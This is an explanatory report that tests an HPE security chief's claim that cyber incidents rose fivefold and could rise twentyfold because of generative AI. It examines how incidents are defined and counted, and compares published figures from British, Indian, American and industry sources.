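# The claim that generative AI could multiply cyber incidents twentyfold

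## What HPE's security chief said, and the reasoning behind it

In February 2026 Aman Raheja, the head of information security at the American technology company Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), said that cybersecurity incidents had risen fivefold over the previous year and could rise more than twentyfold in the coming one. His reasoning was that generative AI, which produces text, code, sound or images on request, enables more people to carry out attacks and lets them work at a larger scale. The journalist Aashish Aryan (2026) reported the forecast in *Cybersecurity incidents could surge 20 pc this year*, published on the Indian news site Rediff on 11 February.

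A cyber incident is an event that harms, or seriously threatens, the security of a computer system or its data, though the organizations that count incidents define them differently. A twentyfold rise means growth to twenty times the starting level, so a hospital that had one incident a month would face one roughly every day and a half. The year in question ends in February 2027.

### How an attack works

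A criminal group that wants money from that hospital might start with phishing, which uses deceptive messages to lure people into revealing passwords, sending money or running harmful software. For example, an email that seems to come from the IT department might ask a nurse to log in again on a page that the criminals control, which would give them her password. Criminals can also steal money through phishing alone. On HPE's *Technology Now*, a podcast for which Raheja gave a separate interview, the presenters cited news reports of scammers who used phishing emails to take more than $100 million from two large technology companies between 2013 and 2015. They also cited the case of a finance worker in Hong Kong who sent scammers $25 million in 2024 after a video call with a deepfake, an AI-made imitation of a real person.

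Attackers can also get in through a vulnerability, which is a flaw in software or its configuration. HPE's *Security and reliability*, a page on how the company protects its products and systems, defines a vulnerability as a flaw that lets an attacker compromise a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. This means the attacker can read data, alter it or put the system out of service. To use the flaw, the attacker also needs an exploit, which is code or a technique that takes advantage of it. Writing an exploit can take a good deal of skill, which is why AI's ability to write code matters here.

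Once inside, the group may use ransomware to lock the hospital's files and demand payment for the key, often also threatening to publish stolen patient records.

Generative AI can help with separate pieces of this work, such as drafting the email or writing the exploit, while a person puts the pieces together. An AI agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out many steps towards a goal with little human direction. It could in principle look for a weak system, try a way in, read the error message and try another. Raheja does not mention agents in Aryan's article, but official guidance covered them by the end of the year. Geller (2026) reported in *CISA shares advice for repelling agentic AI–fueled cyberattacks* that the US government's cybersecurity agency considered many of its longstanding best practices still critical against hackers with the new tools.

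### The interview

Aryan's article appears to be the only public record of the conversation. Rediff's page leaves the line for the original source blank, and no earlier newspaper version, transcript or recording seems to be available. Aryan paraphrases Raheja's two figures in his opening sentence, writing that the number has "surged five-fold" and "could increase over 20-fold". Without another record, readers cannot tell whether Raheja spoke of "incidents" or "attacks", whether he attached a condition that Aryan left out, or whether he blamed generative AI for the past rise as well as the one he predicted.

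The article's headline has "20 pc", the usual Indian abbreviation for 20 per cent, while its text has "20-fold". A 20% rise would bring incidents to only 1.2 times the starting level. Whoever wrote the headline most likely made a mistake, since the list of key points that Rediff printed with the article also has "20-fold". A 20% rise after a fivefold one would also be a sharp slowdown, and it would be odd for Raheja to warn of that in an interview about how fast the threat is changing. Without a transcript, though, nobody outside the conversation can rule out that the mistake is in the text.

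Raheja said generative AI helps attackers in two ways. It lets them send phishing messages to millions of users in much less time than before. He said attackers also now instruct large language models, the systems behind chatbots, to write new and more sophisticated programs that exploit vulnerabilities in organisations' networks.

Both describe what attackers do, not what happens to their targets. Ten times as many phishing emails will cause ten times as many incidents only if spam filters and wary employees stop the same share of them as before. AI-written exploits might raise the share of attacks that succeed, while many more crude messages that filters already recognise might lower it.

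Raheja also told Aryan that ransomware "is gaining new dimensions", without giving further detail, and that attacks by state actors would continue as geopolitical conditions shift. In the quoted remarks he ties neither threat to AI, although Rediff's key points list ransomware among the things that hackers use generative AI to scale up. State attacks matter to the forecast because hostile governments could increase the number of incidents for reasons unrelated to the price of an attack. Raheja said that the ranking of the most affected industries moves in a cycle but always comes back to banking, finance, healthcare and defence.

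He advised companies to keep training users to be wary, model the threats they might face, put technical controls at several levels, and add behaviour-based detection (which spots departures from normal activity) to rule-based systems. He also advised them to tailor all of these measures to their own networks.

Aryan does not report where either number comes from. HPE published a report on the threats it observed during 2025 only the next month, and the article does not refer to it. Aryan also does not give Raheja's definition of an incident, which greatly affects the count. According to HPE's security page, the company's monitoring system records 3.5 billion events every day. Nearly all activity of that kind is harmless, and a count of "incidents" could include all of it, only the few cases that end with stolen data, or something in between.

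It is also unclear whether Raheja meant that incidents had multiplied at HPE, among its customers, or worldwide. HPE bought the network-equipment maker Juniper Networks in 2025, which gave it more staff and machines to defend, so its own count could have risen even if attackers had done nothing new. A figure for HPE's customers would depend on who those customers were, and no single body counts incidents worldwide.

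The method behind the forecast is also missing. Twentyfold might be the output of a model, an extension of the recent trend, or a round number used to convey alarm. The word "could" gives no probability either, so almost no outcome would disprove the literal claim. If incidents only doubled in a year, that would not prove that a twentyfold rise had been impossible. The forecast is worth testing only if it means that Raheja thought a rise of that size was realistic.

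### Raheja and HPE

A chief information security officer, or CISO, is the executive responsible for protecting an organisation's systems and data. Board Cybersecurity's *Hewlett Packard Enterprise Co 10-K Cybersecurity GRC* (2025), which reproduces the cybersecurity section of HPE's annual report to US regulators, describes the job there. The global CISO leads the organisation that sets security standards and decides which vulnerabilities to fix first. His staff run a defence centre that watches for intrusions and investigates them. They also train employees and test them with fake phishing emails. He reports to the chief operating and legal officer and briefs the board's audit committee.

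The filing does not name the CISO, but it dates his arrival to January 2025. HPE's *Speakers*, a list for a company event in June 2026, identifies Raheja as senior vice president and global CISO. If he is the person in the filing, he saw incidents rise fivefold in roughly his first year at the company. SecureWorld's *About the Speaker*, an older conference biography, lists earlier jobs at Citibank, the prescription-drug manager Express Scripts, the Canadian bank BMO and the American health insurer Humana, where he was also CISO. He has therefore worked in banking and healthcare, two of the sectors he called most exposed.

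HPE sells servers, data storage, cloud services and networking equipment to businesses and governments. About 61% of its revenue in the 2025 financial year came from outside the United States, according to its annual report, *Form 10-K* (2025). The company also sells security products, including firewalls, which filter the traffic entering and leaving a network. HPE (2026) reported security revenue of $255 million for the quarter to 31 January 2026, more than double the figure a year earlier, though the Juniper purchase accounts for some of that growth.

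So the company stands to gain when customers worry about attacks. Some of Raheja's advice is also close to what HPE sells. *Hewlett Packard Enterprise redefines cloud-based security with expansive solutions*, a 2025 announcement, already promoted "multi-layered" protection. Six weeks after the interview, HPE (2026) launched new firewalls at the RSA Conference, a large security trade event, along with tools to control how companies' staff and systems use AI.

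HPE's security business probably gives Raheja only a weak motive to stress the danger. Security brought in less than 3% of HPE's $9.3 billion in revenue that quarter, and Raheja's job is to defend the company, while a different executive, David Hughes, runs the business that sells security. A CISO has a more ordinary motive, because security departments compete for budgets like any other. But the job also gives him a view of attacks that few outsiders have.

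HPE also has an interest in playing down the threat, because a listed company does not want investors to think its defences are failing. In its December 2025 annual report, it told them that no cybersecurity threat had so far materially affected its business, operations or finances. Incidents at HPE could still have risen fivefold if most of them were small. But if Raheja was counting HPE's own cases, he was probably not describing a fivefold rise in serious damage to the company.

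HPE sells firewalls, so its executives would have reason to warn of a surge in incidents whether or not one was under way. Their warning alone is therefore weak evidence that incidents rose fivefold, which is a reason to want figures from another source. HPE's commercial interest is not evidence that the warning was false.

### The argument in steps

Raheja did not set out a formal argument in the remarks Aryan reports. The reconstruction below adds the steps needed to get from his observations to his forecast.

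1. **Incidents rose fivefold in a year.** Raheja offered this as a fact about the recent past. It makes a further steep rise look less outlandish.
2. **Generative AI cuts the cost of attacks.** He spoke of access, speed and scale, and did not mention money. But an attacker who needs less skill and less time for each attempt is paying less for it.
3. **Cheaper attacks mean more attacks.** This link is only implicit in the interview. It assumes that cost was what held attackers back, and not, say, a shortage of victims worth robbing or the difficulty of collecting and laundering the proceeds.
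4. **Defences will not absorb the increase.** Raheja said that user awareness is becoming less effective as attacks grow more sophisticated, and that hiring more people will not be enough. He was not a pessimist about defence in general, though. Once companies tailor their detection and feed the results back into their protection, he said, "things will continue to get better".

Therefore, incidents could rise more than twentyfold in the coming year.

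Even if all four premises are true, they support a rise in incidents but don't show how large it would be. Deriving a twentyfold increase would require knowing how far the cost of an attack has fallen, how many more attacks result, and what share of them succeeds. Raheja gave no figure for any of these.

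## What counts as an incident, and what "twentyfold" would mean

Anyone checking whether incidents have multiplied by twenty must first decide what to count. A large company's systems can log billions of events a day, while a country may have only a few hundred serious attacks a year.

### From event to breach

*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), a guide from the US standards body NIST, defines an event as any observable occurrence that involves computing assets. For the nurse in the phishing example, signing in at the start of her shift is an event. A security event is one that a security monitoring system records. HPE records 3.5 billion of these a day, or about 40,000 a second. HPE's *2023 Cybersecurity Annual Report* (2023) put the 2022 figure at 2.6 billion a day. This growth is weak evidence about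 attackers, because a company also logs more events when it connects more machines or turns on more detailed logging.

No team can read that many records. Nelson and colleagues recommend software that filters them down to a number people can examine and alerts staff to the suspicious ones. The hospital's security team might get an alert that the nurse's account has just signed in from abroad, though she may be on holiday.

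An attempted attack is a hostile action against a target, whether or not it succeeds. The criminals' email to the nurse counts as an attempt even if she deletes it. Writers on security often fail to distinguish attempts from incidents. In January 2026 IT Brief India summarised figures from the security company Check Point as a 70% surge in weekly cyber attacks, "with nearly 2,000 incidents per organisation". No organisation could survive 2,000 successful attacks a week for long, so nearly all of these must be attempts.

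NIST's guide takes its definition of an incident from a 2014 US law. The definition covers anything that, without lawful authority, "actually or imminently jeopardizes" the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or a system, as well as violations of security policies and imminent threats of violations. So the hospital has an incident when the criminals log in with the nurse's password, and it may also have one when a doctor installs forbidden software. NIST's glossary entry for *cybersecurity incident* lists both this definition and a narrower one, under which an event counts only if it has had an impact that calls for response and recovery.

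Other official wording is broader. *Where to Report a Cyber Incident*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), includes attempts to gain unauthorised access among the activities commonly recognised as incidents. In India, where Raheja's interview appeared, the government's response agency CERT-In issued rules in 2022 that require organisations to report listed types of incident within six hours of noticing them. The list includes targeted scanning of critical networks, which may only be preparation for an attack.

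HPE has used the word "incident" broadly. In its 2023 report, it attributed more than half of the incidents its security centre investigated to users' own actions, such as trying to install infected software or running cryptocurrency-mining programs. HPE's controls had blocked those actions. If Raheja was counting the same way, his fivefold rise could include many cases in which no outsider got in. But he appears to have joined the company after that report came out, and HPE may have changed its definition since.

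Nelson and colleagues advise each organisation to declare an incident when an event meets the organisation's own criteria. Two companies that suffer identical attacks can therefore report different totals, and either can change its total by rewriting its criteria.

A breach is an incident in which someone gains unauthorised access to data. The hospital has had a breach if the criminals open patient records from the nurse's account, but not if they only knock its website offline, though that is still an incident.

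### Grading incidents by severity

Some national agencies also grade incidents by how much harm they do or threaten. The British scale dates from 2018 and has six levels, which the NCSC's *Categorising UK cyber incidents* sets out:

| Category | Name | What qualifies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | National cyber emergency | Lasting disruption of essential services, or harm to national security, with severe economic or social effects or deaths |
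| 2 | Highly significant | Serious impact on central government, essential services, the economy or much of the population |
| 3 | Significant | Serious impact on a large organisation or local government, or considerable risk to central government or essential services |
| 4 | Substantial | Serious impact on a medium-sized organisation, or considerable risk to a large one or to local government |
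| 5 | Moderate | An attack on a small organisation, considerable risk to a medium-sized one, or early signs of activity against a large one or the government |
| 6 | Localised | An attack on an individual, or early signs of activity against a small or medium-sized organisation |

The NCSC and law enforcement, not the victim, assign an incident's category, as the Scottish Government's *Public sector cyber incident co-ordination procedure* explains. Incidents in the top three categories are "nationally significant". In the year to August 2025, the NCSC received 1,727 tips, treated 429 of them as incidents needing its support, and classed 204 as nationally significant, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK* (2025).

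Nearly half of the incidents the NCSC handled were therefore in the top three categories. New Zealand's NCSC uses a similar six-level scale, and placed a 2021 ransomware attack on the Waikato District Health Board in the second-highest category. Its *quarter three cyber security insights 2025* (2025) lists only 5 of that quarter's 1,200 reports in the top three. This roughly hundredfold difference is a poor guide to how serious attacks are in each country, because police forces lead the response to Britain's minor cases. Most of those probably never enter the NCSC's 429, while New Zealand's total includes 1,101 reports in the lowest category alone.

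Those minor reports dominate the New Zealand total. If they rose twentyfold and nothing else changed, the total would rise more than eighteenfold with no increase in serious attacks.

### Hard cases

Suppose a gang sends a phishing email to a million inboxes, and 200 people at 150 companies enter their passwords. This is one campaign and a million attempted attacks. Nelson and colleagues give the example of an incident in which an attacker uses phishing emails to take over accounts and then commits fraud with them. By that standard, the gang may have caused 150 incidents if each company counts once, or 200 if each account does.

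HPE's published counts depend heavily on the unit. For 2022 the company reported blocking about 1 billion "email threat vectors" in total, and an average of 1,060 phishing emails a day, or fewer than 400,000 a year. The same report elsewhere describes the daily phishing emails as distinct attempts, so that figure may count each message once, however many copies arrived. HPE's report on threats during 2025 groups attacks into campaigns. Attackers used more than 147,000 malicious domains and nearly 58,000 malware files across these campaigns, according to Tech Edition's *HPE report finds cybercrime operations scaling with enterprise-like precision*.

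If a gang used generative AI to send 20 million emails instead of 1 million, attempted attacks would rise twentyfold, but the number of campaigns would stay the same.

A break-in at a supplier raises a similar problem. Suppose criminals tamper with a software company's product and 500 customers install it. NIST's guide lists this kind of attack as an example of an incident, but its definition also fits each customer, whose systems are now in danger, so the total could be 1 or 501. Britain's Cyber Monitoring Centre groups the victims together. It rates the severity of cyber events that affect multiple organisations and could cost more than £100 million, The Independent reported when the centre began work. Counting suppliers is a better way to measure how busy attackers are. Counting customers better shows how many organisations need to respond, though a break-in at one supplier can make that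 count jump fivefold in a year.

Quick defences also complicate the count, because a company that gets better at stopping intruders early could suffer much less harm while its incident count stays the same. Suppose security software removes an intruder from a company's network after ten minutes, before they have read any data. The company has had no breach, but it has had an incident under NIST's broad definition, because the intruder endangered its systems. It may not have had one under the narrow definition if nothing needed repair. On the British scale, early signs of activity against a large organisation are enough for category 5.

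Better detection can even make the count rise. Suppose 100 intruders get into a company's systems every year and its old software finds 30 of them. The company then buys a detector that finds 60. In its first year the detector also searches old logs and finds 30 intrusions missed the year before. The company records 90 incidents, three times as many as the previous year, although attackers have done nothing different. The next year it records 60. Raheja advised companies to add behaviour-based detection, and those that follow his advice may well report more incidents.

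The fairest way to test his forecast would be to count successful intrusions, date each one from when it began, and apply the same threshold in both years. Events, alerts and blocked emails can all rise twentyfold without any increase in victims.

### The size of a twentyfold rise

If incidents grow fivefold over a year at a steady rate, they increase by about 14% a month and double every 5.2 months. Twentyfold growth in a year means an increase of about 28% a month, with a doubling every 2.8 months. A fivefold rise is an increase of 400%, and a twentyfold rise is an increase of 1,900%.

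These figures assume Raheja measured each rise from the start of its own year, but he might have measured both from the level before the first rise. The table shows what each reading would mean for an organisation that had 100 incidents in February 2025 and 500 in February 2026. It also includes the 20% rise in Rediff's headline.

| Reading of the forecast | Incidents in February 2027 | Growth over the forecast year | Monthly growth | Doubling time |
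|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty times the February 2026 level | 10,000 | Twentyfold | 28% | 2.8 months |
| Twenty times the February 2025 level | 2,000 | Fourfold | 12% | 6 months |
| 20% above the February 2026 level | 600 | 1.2-fold | 1.5% | Nearly 4 years |

On the first reading, incidents would rise a hundredfold in two years. On the second, they would grow more slowly than they did the year before, when they rose fivefold.

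The wording in Rediff favours the first reading, because Aryan wrote that incidents could increase "over 20-fold in the coming year". Raheja's remark that the pace of change now stands out more than the change itself also fits an acceleration better than a slowdown. However, the second reading fits a simple continuation of the trend. If incidents rose fivefold again, they would reach 25 times their February 2025 level, which is "over 20-fold", and a reporter could easily have dropped the starting point when paraphrasing Raheja. Nothing in the article shows that this happened, so the first reading remains the natural one.

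The meaning of "twentyfold" also depends on whether the forecast compares months or whole years. Suppose monthly incidents grew to five times their starting level in the first year and then to twenty times that new level in the second, at a constant percentage rate within each year. The second year's total would be only about thirteen times the first's, because most of the growth would come in the last few months. Any test of the forecast against annual totals would need to allow for this.

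A twentyfold rise in serious attacks would be hard to miss. Britain's 204 nationally significant incidents come to about four a week, and twenty times as many would be about eleven a day.

Some measures cannot show a twentyfold rise. Surveys often report the share of organisations that had an incident in the past year. If that share starts above 5%, it cannot grow twentyfold, because it would exceed 100%. This is true even if each victim suffers far more attacks.

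### What "could" commits a forecaster to

When a security chief puts a number in a warning, listeners reasonably take him to mean that an increase of that size is likely enough to prepare for, even though Raheja's "could" literally means only that such an increase is possible.

How likely a threat must be to justify preparing for it depends on what the preparation costs. A hospital might sensibly pay for an extra set of backups because of a 2% chance of losing its patient records, but it would be foolish to hire twenty times as many security staff because of a 2% chance that incidents will rise twentyfold. Without a probability, the hospital's managers cannot tell which kind of response Raheja's warning justifies.

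To be scored, a forecast needs a probability, a measure and a date. One version that would meet the test is:

> There is a 10% chance that HPE will confirm at least twenty times as many intrusions that began between 11 February 2026 and 10 February 2027 as began in the twelve months before. An intrusion is any case in which an outsider gained unauthorised access to an HPE system or account. Each counts once, however many machines it reached, and only if HPE found it within 90 days. Systems HPE acquired with Juniper do not count.

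The 10% is only an illustration, since Raheja gave no figure. Under the other terms, emails that nobody falls for do not count, but an intruder who stays for ten minutes does. The 90-day limit keeps a new detector from adding a backlog of old intrusions to the second year's total, but it would not correct for a detector that also finds more of the new ones. On 11 May 2027, HPE could check whether the forecast came true, but nobody else could unless HPE published both totals.

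Even a 10% chance of a twentyfold increase would matter to someone planning a budget. With a 90% chance of no change, the average outcome would still be 2.9 times as many incidents.

One result would not show whether 10% was the right figure, because an event with a 10% chance should fail to happen nine times out of ten. Forecasting researchers deal with this by scoring many predictions from the same person. A common measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not), so lower scores are better. A forecaster who said 10% would score 0.01 if the rise did not happen and 0.81 if it did, while one who said 60% would score 0.36 if it did not and 0.16 if it did. A forecast that says only that incidents "could" rise cannot be scored this way because it gives no probability.

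## Whether incidents rose fivefold in the year before the statement

Raheja's claim about the past is easier to test than his forecast, because governments and security companies have published counts that cover most of the year he was describing. Aryan did not report how Raheja defined an incident, so no single count can confirm or refute the claim. But if incidents in general had risen fivefold, at least some of the counts should show a rise of roughly that size.

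Most of the counts are annual totals, which can understate a fivefold rise within a year. Suppose attackers caused 100 incidents a month throughout 2024, and the monthly number then grew by a constant percentage to reach 500 by the end of 2025. The 2025 total would be only about 2.5 times the 2024 total, because the early months would have had far fewer incidents than the last. A fivefold rise in the annual total would match Raheja's claim on its plainest reading, but a 2.5-fold rise would be enough on a generous one. A jump in the last weeks of 2025 would barely change the annual total, but unless it was a brief spike, incidents would remain visibly higher in 2026.

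### Britain

The number of incidents that needed support from Britain's NCSC did not rise in the year to August 2025. The agency dealt with 429, and its *Risk facing UK widely underestimated, cyber chief to warn* (2024) gives totals of 430 for the previous year and 371 for the year before that. Reports to the agency fell by 12% to 1,727, from the 1,957 given in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Cyber-Attacks Surge as Threats Hit Harder, Warns NCSC* (2024).

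Infosecurity Magazine reported that the number of incidents the NCSC classed as nationally significant rose from 89 to 204 over the same period. Someone could therefore use the NCSC's figures for these months to show either that cyber incidents were stable, by citing the first pair of numbers, or that they had more than doubled, by citing the second.

Less serious incidents fell by about a third, from 341 to 225, which offset the rise in nationally significant ones. Perhaps serious attacks became much more common and took staff time away from smaller cases. Staff may also have become more willing to class an incident as nationally significant. Most of the growth was in the least serious part of that group, where a change in judgement would matter most. Category 3 incidents rose from 77 to 186, while the more serious category 2 incidents rose from 12 to 18.

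A looser threshold probably does not explain the whole rise, because category 2 incidents rose by half and are harder to confuse with minor ones. The director of GCHQ, the NCSC's parent agency, cited recent attacks on the retailers Marks & Spencer and the Co-op and on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover, all of which made national news.

A rise to 2.3 times the earlier level is close to the generous reading of Raheja's claim, and no other broad count comes as close. But it covers a few hundred of the worst cases in one country, over a period that ended more than five months before he spoke.

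### India and the United States

Raheja's interview appeared on an Indian site, so he or his interviewer may have had Indian figures in mind. CERT-In recorded 2,944,248 incidents in 2025 and about 2.04 million in 2024, according to home ministry figures in Telecom Live's *Cyber security incidents more than doubled since 2021* (2026). This 44% rise was larger than the previous year's 28%, but well short of the fivefold rise in one year that Raheja described. The 2025 total was about 2.5 times the 1,158,208 incidents that the agency recorded in 2020.

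The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (2025) told parliament that the count includes incidents "reported to and tracked by" the agency, so it mixes incidents that victims disclose with those CERT-In finds itself. A second government series, in the Press Information Bureau's *Curbing Cyber Frauds in Digital India* (2025), shows cybersecurity incidents rising from 1.03 million in 2022 to 2.27 million in 2024, while CERT-In's table shows them rising from 1.39 million to 2.04 million. The two series evidently count different things. Even the steeper one grew only 2.2-fold in two years.

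The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 1,008,597 complaints from people and companies in 2025, up 17% from 859,532 in 2024, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*.

Most of these complaints concern fraud, extortion or deceptive messages and involve no break-in to a computer system. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) classes five kinds of complaint as cyber threats: data breaches, ransomware, other malware (harmful software), botnets (networks of hijacked devices) and SIM swaps, in which a criminal takes over a victim's phone number. Together these rose 21%, from 8,370 to 10,153. They make up about 1% of all complaints, so the total is a very poor measure of intrusions.

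Malware complaints doubled from 441 to 893, and ransomware complaints rose 14% to 3,611. But complaints about phishing and spoofing (faking a sender's identity) fell slightly, from 193,407 to 191,561, after falling by about a third the year before. This decline seems to conflict with Raheja's account that AI lets criminals send phishing messages to millions of people much faster. Filters may have stopped the extra messages, or people may no longer bother to report them.

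The money lost to phishing and spoofing tripled, however, from $70 million to $216 million. More convincing messages could have caused the increase, but so could a few very large thefts.

### Counts by security companies

The American telecoms company Verizon compiles one of the best-known collections of incidents, using cases from almost a hundred contributors, including police forces, insurers and firms that investigate break-ins. Its *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) covers more than 31,000 incidents between November 2024 and October 2025, of which more than 22,000 were confirmed breaches. The previous edition had 12,195 breaches, according to The Machine Herald (2026), a machine-written news site that credits the figure to the trade publication SecurityWeek. Breaches in the collection therefore rose by about 80%.

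It is hard to tell how much of that increase reflects more breaches in the world. Verizon calls its data a sample of convenience, meaning it uses the cases its contributors happen to have. A new contributor with a large archive would raise the total even if breaches had not become more common. The mix of cases also changed. Incidents of all kinds rose by only about 40%, from roughly 22,000, while confirmed breaches went from just over half of the collection to about 70%.

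Break-ins through suppliers probably explain much of the growth. Verizon found that outside companies such as software suppliers had some part in 48% of breaches, and that this share had risen by 60%, so it was 30% the year before. Applying these shares to the two totals gives about 3,700 such breaches in the earlier year and 10,600 in the later one. Other breaches rose by only about a third. One compromised supplier can lead to a separate recorded breach for each of its customers, so this growth need not mean many more successful operations.

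Another count comes from the leak sites where ransomware groups name their victims. The security company Cyble counted about 6,600 such claims in 2025, up from about 4,300 in 2024, a rise of roughly half. Groups use these lists to press victims who have not paid, so a company that pays quickly may never appear. If more victims refuse to pay, the lists get longer even when the number of attacks stays the same. Verizon found that 69% of the ransomware victims in its latest collection did not pay, and that payments had continued to decline. Groups also sometimes exaggerate, or list a victim that another group has already named.

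Attempted attacks rose more slowly. Check Point estimates that its customers' organisations each faced an average of about 1,670 attacks a week in 2024 and nearly 2,000 in 2025, a rise of about 18%. The 70% rise in IT Brief India's summary is the growth since 2023.

| Count | Earlier period | Later period | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports to Britain's NCSC* | 1,957 | 1,727 | 0.9 |
| Incidents needing the NCSC's support* | 430 | 429 | 1.0 |
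| Nationally significant incidents in Britain* | 89 | 204 | 2.3 |
| Incidents recorded by CERT-In | 2.04 million | 2.94 million | 1.4 |
| All complaints to the FBI's centre | 859,532 | 1,008,597 | 1.2 |
| FBI complaints classed as cyber threats | 8,370 | 10,153 | 1.2 |
| Confirmed breaches in Verizon's collection† | 12,195 | More than 22,000 | 1.8 |
| Ransomware victims on leak sites (Cyble) | About 4,300 | About 6,600 | 1.5 |
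| Weekly attempted attacks per organisation (Check Point) | About 1,670 | Nearly 2,000 | 1.2 |

*Years to August 2024 and August 2025. †Years to October 2024 and October 2025. All other rows compare calendar 2024 with calendar 2025.

No ratio in the table reaches 2.5, let alone 5. The nine counts are not independent, since a single ransomware attack could appear in four or five of them. But they come from organisations with different methods and interests. Check Point and Cyble sell security services and have no obvious reason to understate the danger.

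### Whether the counts could have missed a fivefold rise

Many victims do not report attacks, because they fear for their reputation or never discover the attack, so every count in the table is too low. Underreporting alone does not distort the growth rate. If victims report one in ten incidents each year, reported incidents grow as fast as real ones. Incidents could have risen faster than the counts show only if victims reported a smaller share of them in the second year.

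If incidents in India rose fivefold while CERT-In's total rose by 44%, the share reaching the agency must have dropped by about 71% in one year. The same calculation gives a drop of 76% for the FBI's cyber threat complaints and 64% for Verizon's breaches. Even if the true rise in annual totals was only 2.5-fold, the required drops are 42% for India and about 52% for the FBI. Indian organisations have a legal duty to report incidents within six hours, while people who complain to the FBI's website choose to do so. It is hard to see why both groups would have started reporting so much less of what happened to them in the same year.

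An agency with a fixed number of staff could also miss a surge by taking on only as many cases as it can handle. Two successive totals of 430 and 429 look a little like the work of a team at its limit. But the number of reports sent to the NCSC fell, and that number does not depend on how many cases its staff can take.

Other distortions tend to make growth look larger than it is. Better detection reveals intrusions that victims would once have missed, and agencies can do some of that detection. Infosecurity Magazine reported that the NCSC sent British organisations 542 tailored notifications about incidents affecting them in the year to August 2024, up from 258 the year before. Some of those organisations presumably did not know that anyone had broken in. If some of them then asked for help, the notifications added to the agency's incident count.

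New reporting duties can raise a total too, because organisations start to report incidents they used to keep to themselves. CERT-In introduced its six-hour rule in 2022, but its total for that year was slightly lower than for 2021, and the steep growth came later, in 2024 and 2025. Some of that growth may be a delayed result of the rule, if organisations took time to comply, but the annual totals are not enough to confirm this.

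Better detection and wider reporting probably raised several of these counts during 2025, so the true rise is probably smaller than the table suggests. For Raheja's figure to be right, the counts would need much larger errors in the opposite direction, and nothing in the published data suggests such errors.

### HPE's own study

HPE itself is the most natural place to look for the source of his figure. Five weeks after the interview appeared, the company published HPE Threat Labs' *2026 In the Wild Threat Report* (2026), which covers 2025 and reviews 1,186 active campaigns. Attackers exploited 549 vulnerabilities in these campaigns. They targeted government bodies most often (274 campaigns), followed by finance (211) and technology (179).

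The report gives no figures for 2024, so it cannot support a fivefold rise or any other rate of growth. It describes some kinds of attack as increasing, such as those that use deepfakes, but does not quantify the increases. It describes attacks on critical infrastructure, such as energy and transport, as "rising year-over-year since 2015 and exponentially so since 2022". Exponential growth means growth by the same factor each year, and the factor can be small. Attacks that rise 20% a year are growing exponentially, but they less than double in three years. Fivefold growth every year from 2022 to 2025 would have meant 125 times as many attacks.

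HPE might have had difficulty making a comparison with earlier years even if it had wanted to. Most of the report's statistics come from customers of a Juniper security service and from a network of decoys, machines set up to attract attackers. HPE bought Juniper only in 2025. The researchers added material from public sources and industry groups, so the number of campaigns depends partly on how much others published.

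The decoy figures show how much two measures of the same activity can differ. During 2025 the decoys recorded 44.5 million connection attempts from 372,800 internet addresses, but only 36,600 requests matched the signature of a known attack, fewer than one for every 1,200 attempts. Some of the others may have been attacks that the signatures did not cover, though much traffic of this kind is routine scanning.

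There is little evidence from the decoys that attackers needed AI to reach this scale. The five vulnerabilities attackers tried most often against the decoys were all years old, and four were in home routers or similar networking equipment. The most frequently tried was a 2017 flaw in a Huawei router. Automated programs could exploit such flaws long before generative AI was available. HPE Threat Labs describes criminals using AI to clone voices and make deepfake videos, but it does not count those cases.

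### What could have risen fivefold

The volume of hostile traffic can easily grow fivefold in a year. The decoys received an average of about 119 connection attempts from each address. If the operators of the scanning programs had set them to try five times as often, the total would have passed 220 million without any new attackers. The number of phishing messages can grow in the same way, and the number of blocked attempts with it. Check Point's average shows that the typical organisation did not experience anything like a fivefold rise in 2025, although an individual company could have.

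Attacks labelled as AI-assisted could have risen fivefold too, mainly because the label is new. Suppose a company recorded 2,000 incidents in 2024 and found signs of AI in 20 of them. If it found such signs in 100 the following year and the number of other incidents stayed the same, its AI-related incidents would have risen fivefold while its total rose by 4%. Investigators who have learned to look for AI will also find it more often.

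The FBI's new AI figures show why such labels need care. Its centre received 22,364 AI-related complaints in 2025, with losses of $893 million. Its three-year comparison of complaints has no row for AI, so these figures don't show how fast such complaints grew. The label also covers any complaint that mentions AI. Someone who lost money on a fake investment scheme that promised AI-driven trading could be in the total, even if the criminals never used AI.

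One published AI-related measure came close to a fivefold rise, but it covers employees' non-malicious actions. Many companies use software that raises an alert when staff send confidential data outside the company. Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) found that the use of unauthorised AI services had grown fourfold as a share of the non-malicious actions such software detected. If the total number of those actions also rose by a quarter, the number involving unauthorised AI services rose fivefold.

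A security department may record such cases as incidents, as NIST's broad definition allows and as HPE did with users' own blocked actions in its 2023 report. An employee who pastes source code into a forbidden chatbot could therefore add to the same total as a criminal who breaks in. Over the year Verizon studied, the share of employees who regularly used AI on company devices rose from 15% to 45%. A CISO who saw these alerts multiply might well say, correctly, that generative AI was driving up his recorded incidents, even though the rise had nothing to do with cheaper attacks.

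Money lost can rise more than fivefold because a few cases account for much of the total. In the FBI's data, losses from malware rose fourteenfold in 2025, from $1.4 million to $19.4 million, while complaints only doubled. More than half of the 2025 losses came from the 93 people in their fifties who complained about malware. One or two big losses among them could account for most of the increase.

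Surveys have the same problem, and it is worse because nobody checks the answers. Microsoft researchers Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley examined it in *Sex, Lies and Cybercrime Surveys* (2011). The title refers to surveys in which men report several times as many female partners as women report male ones, which is impossible if the two groups are the same size. Most of the gap comes from a small number of men who claim a hundred or more partners.

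Estimates of cybercrime losses are similarly made by extrapolation, typically by asking a sample of people what they lost and multiplying the average by the population. Florêncio and Herley calculated that in a survey of 1,000 people, one person claiming to have lost $50,000 adds $10 billion to the estimate for a population of 200 million. They also described an American government survey of identity theft whose staff threw out two implausible answers that would have tripled the national estimate. Exaggerated losses do not cancel out, because nobody can report a loss below zero to balance them.

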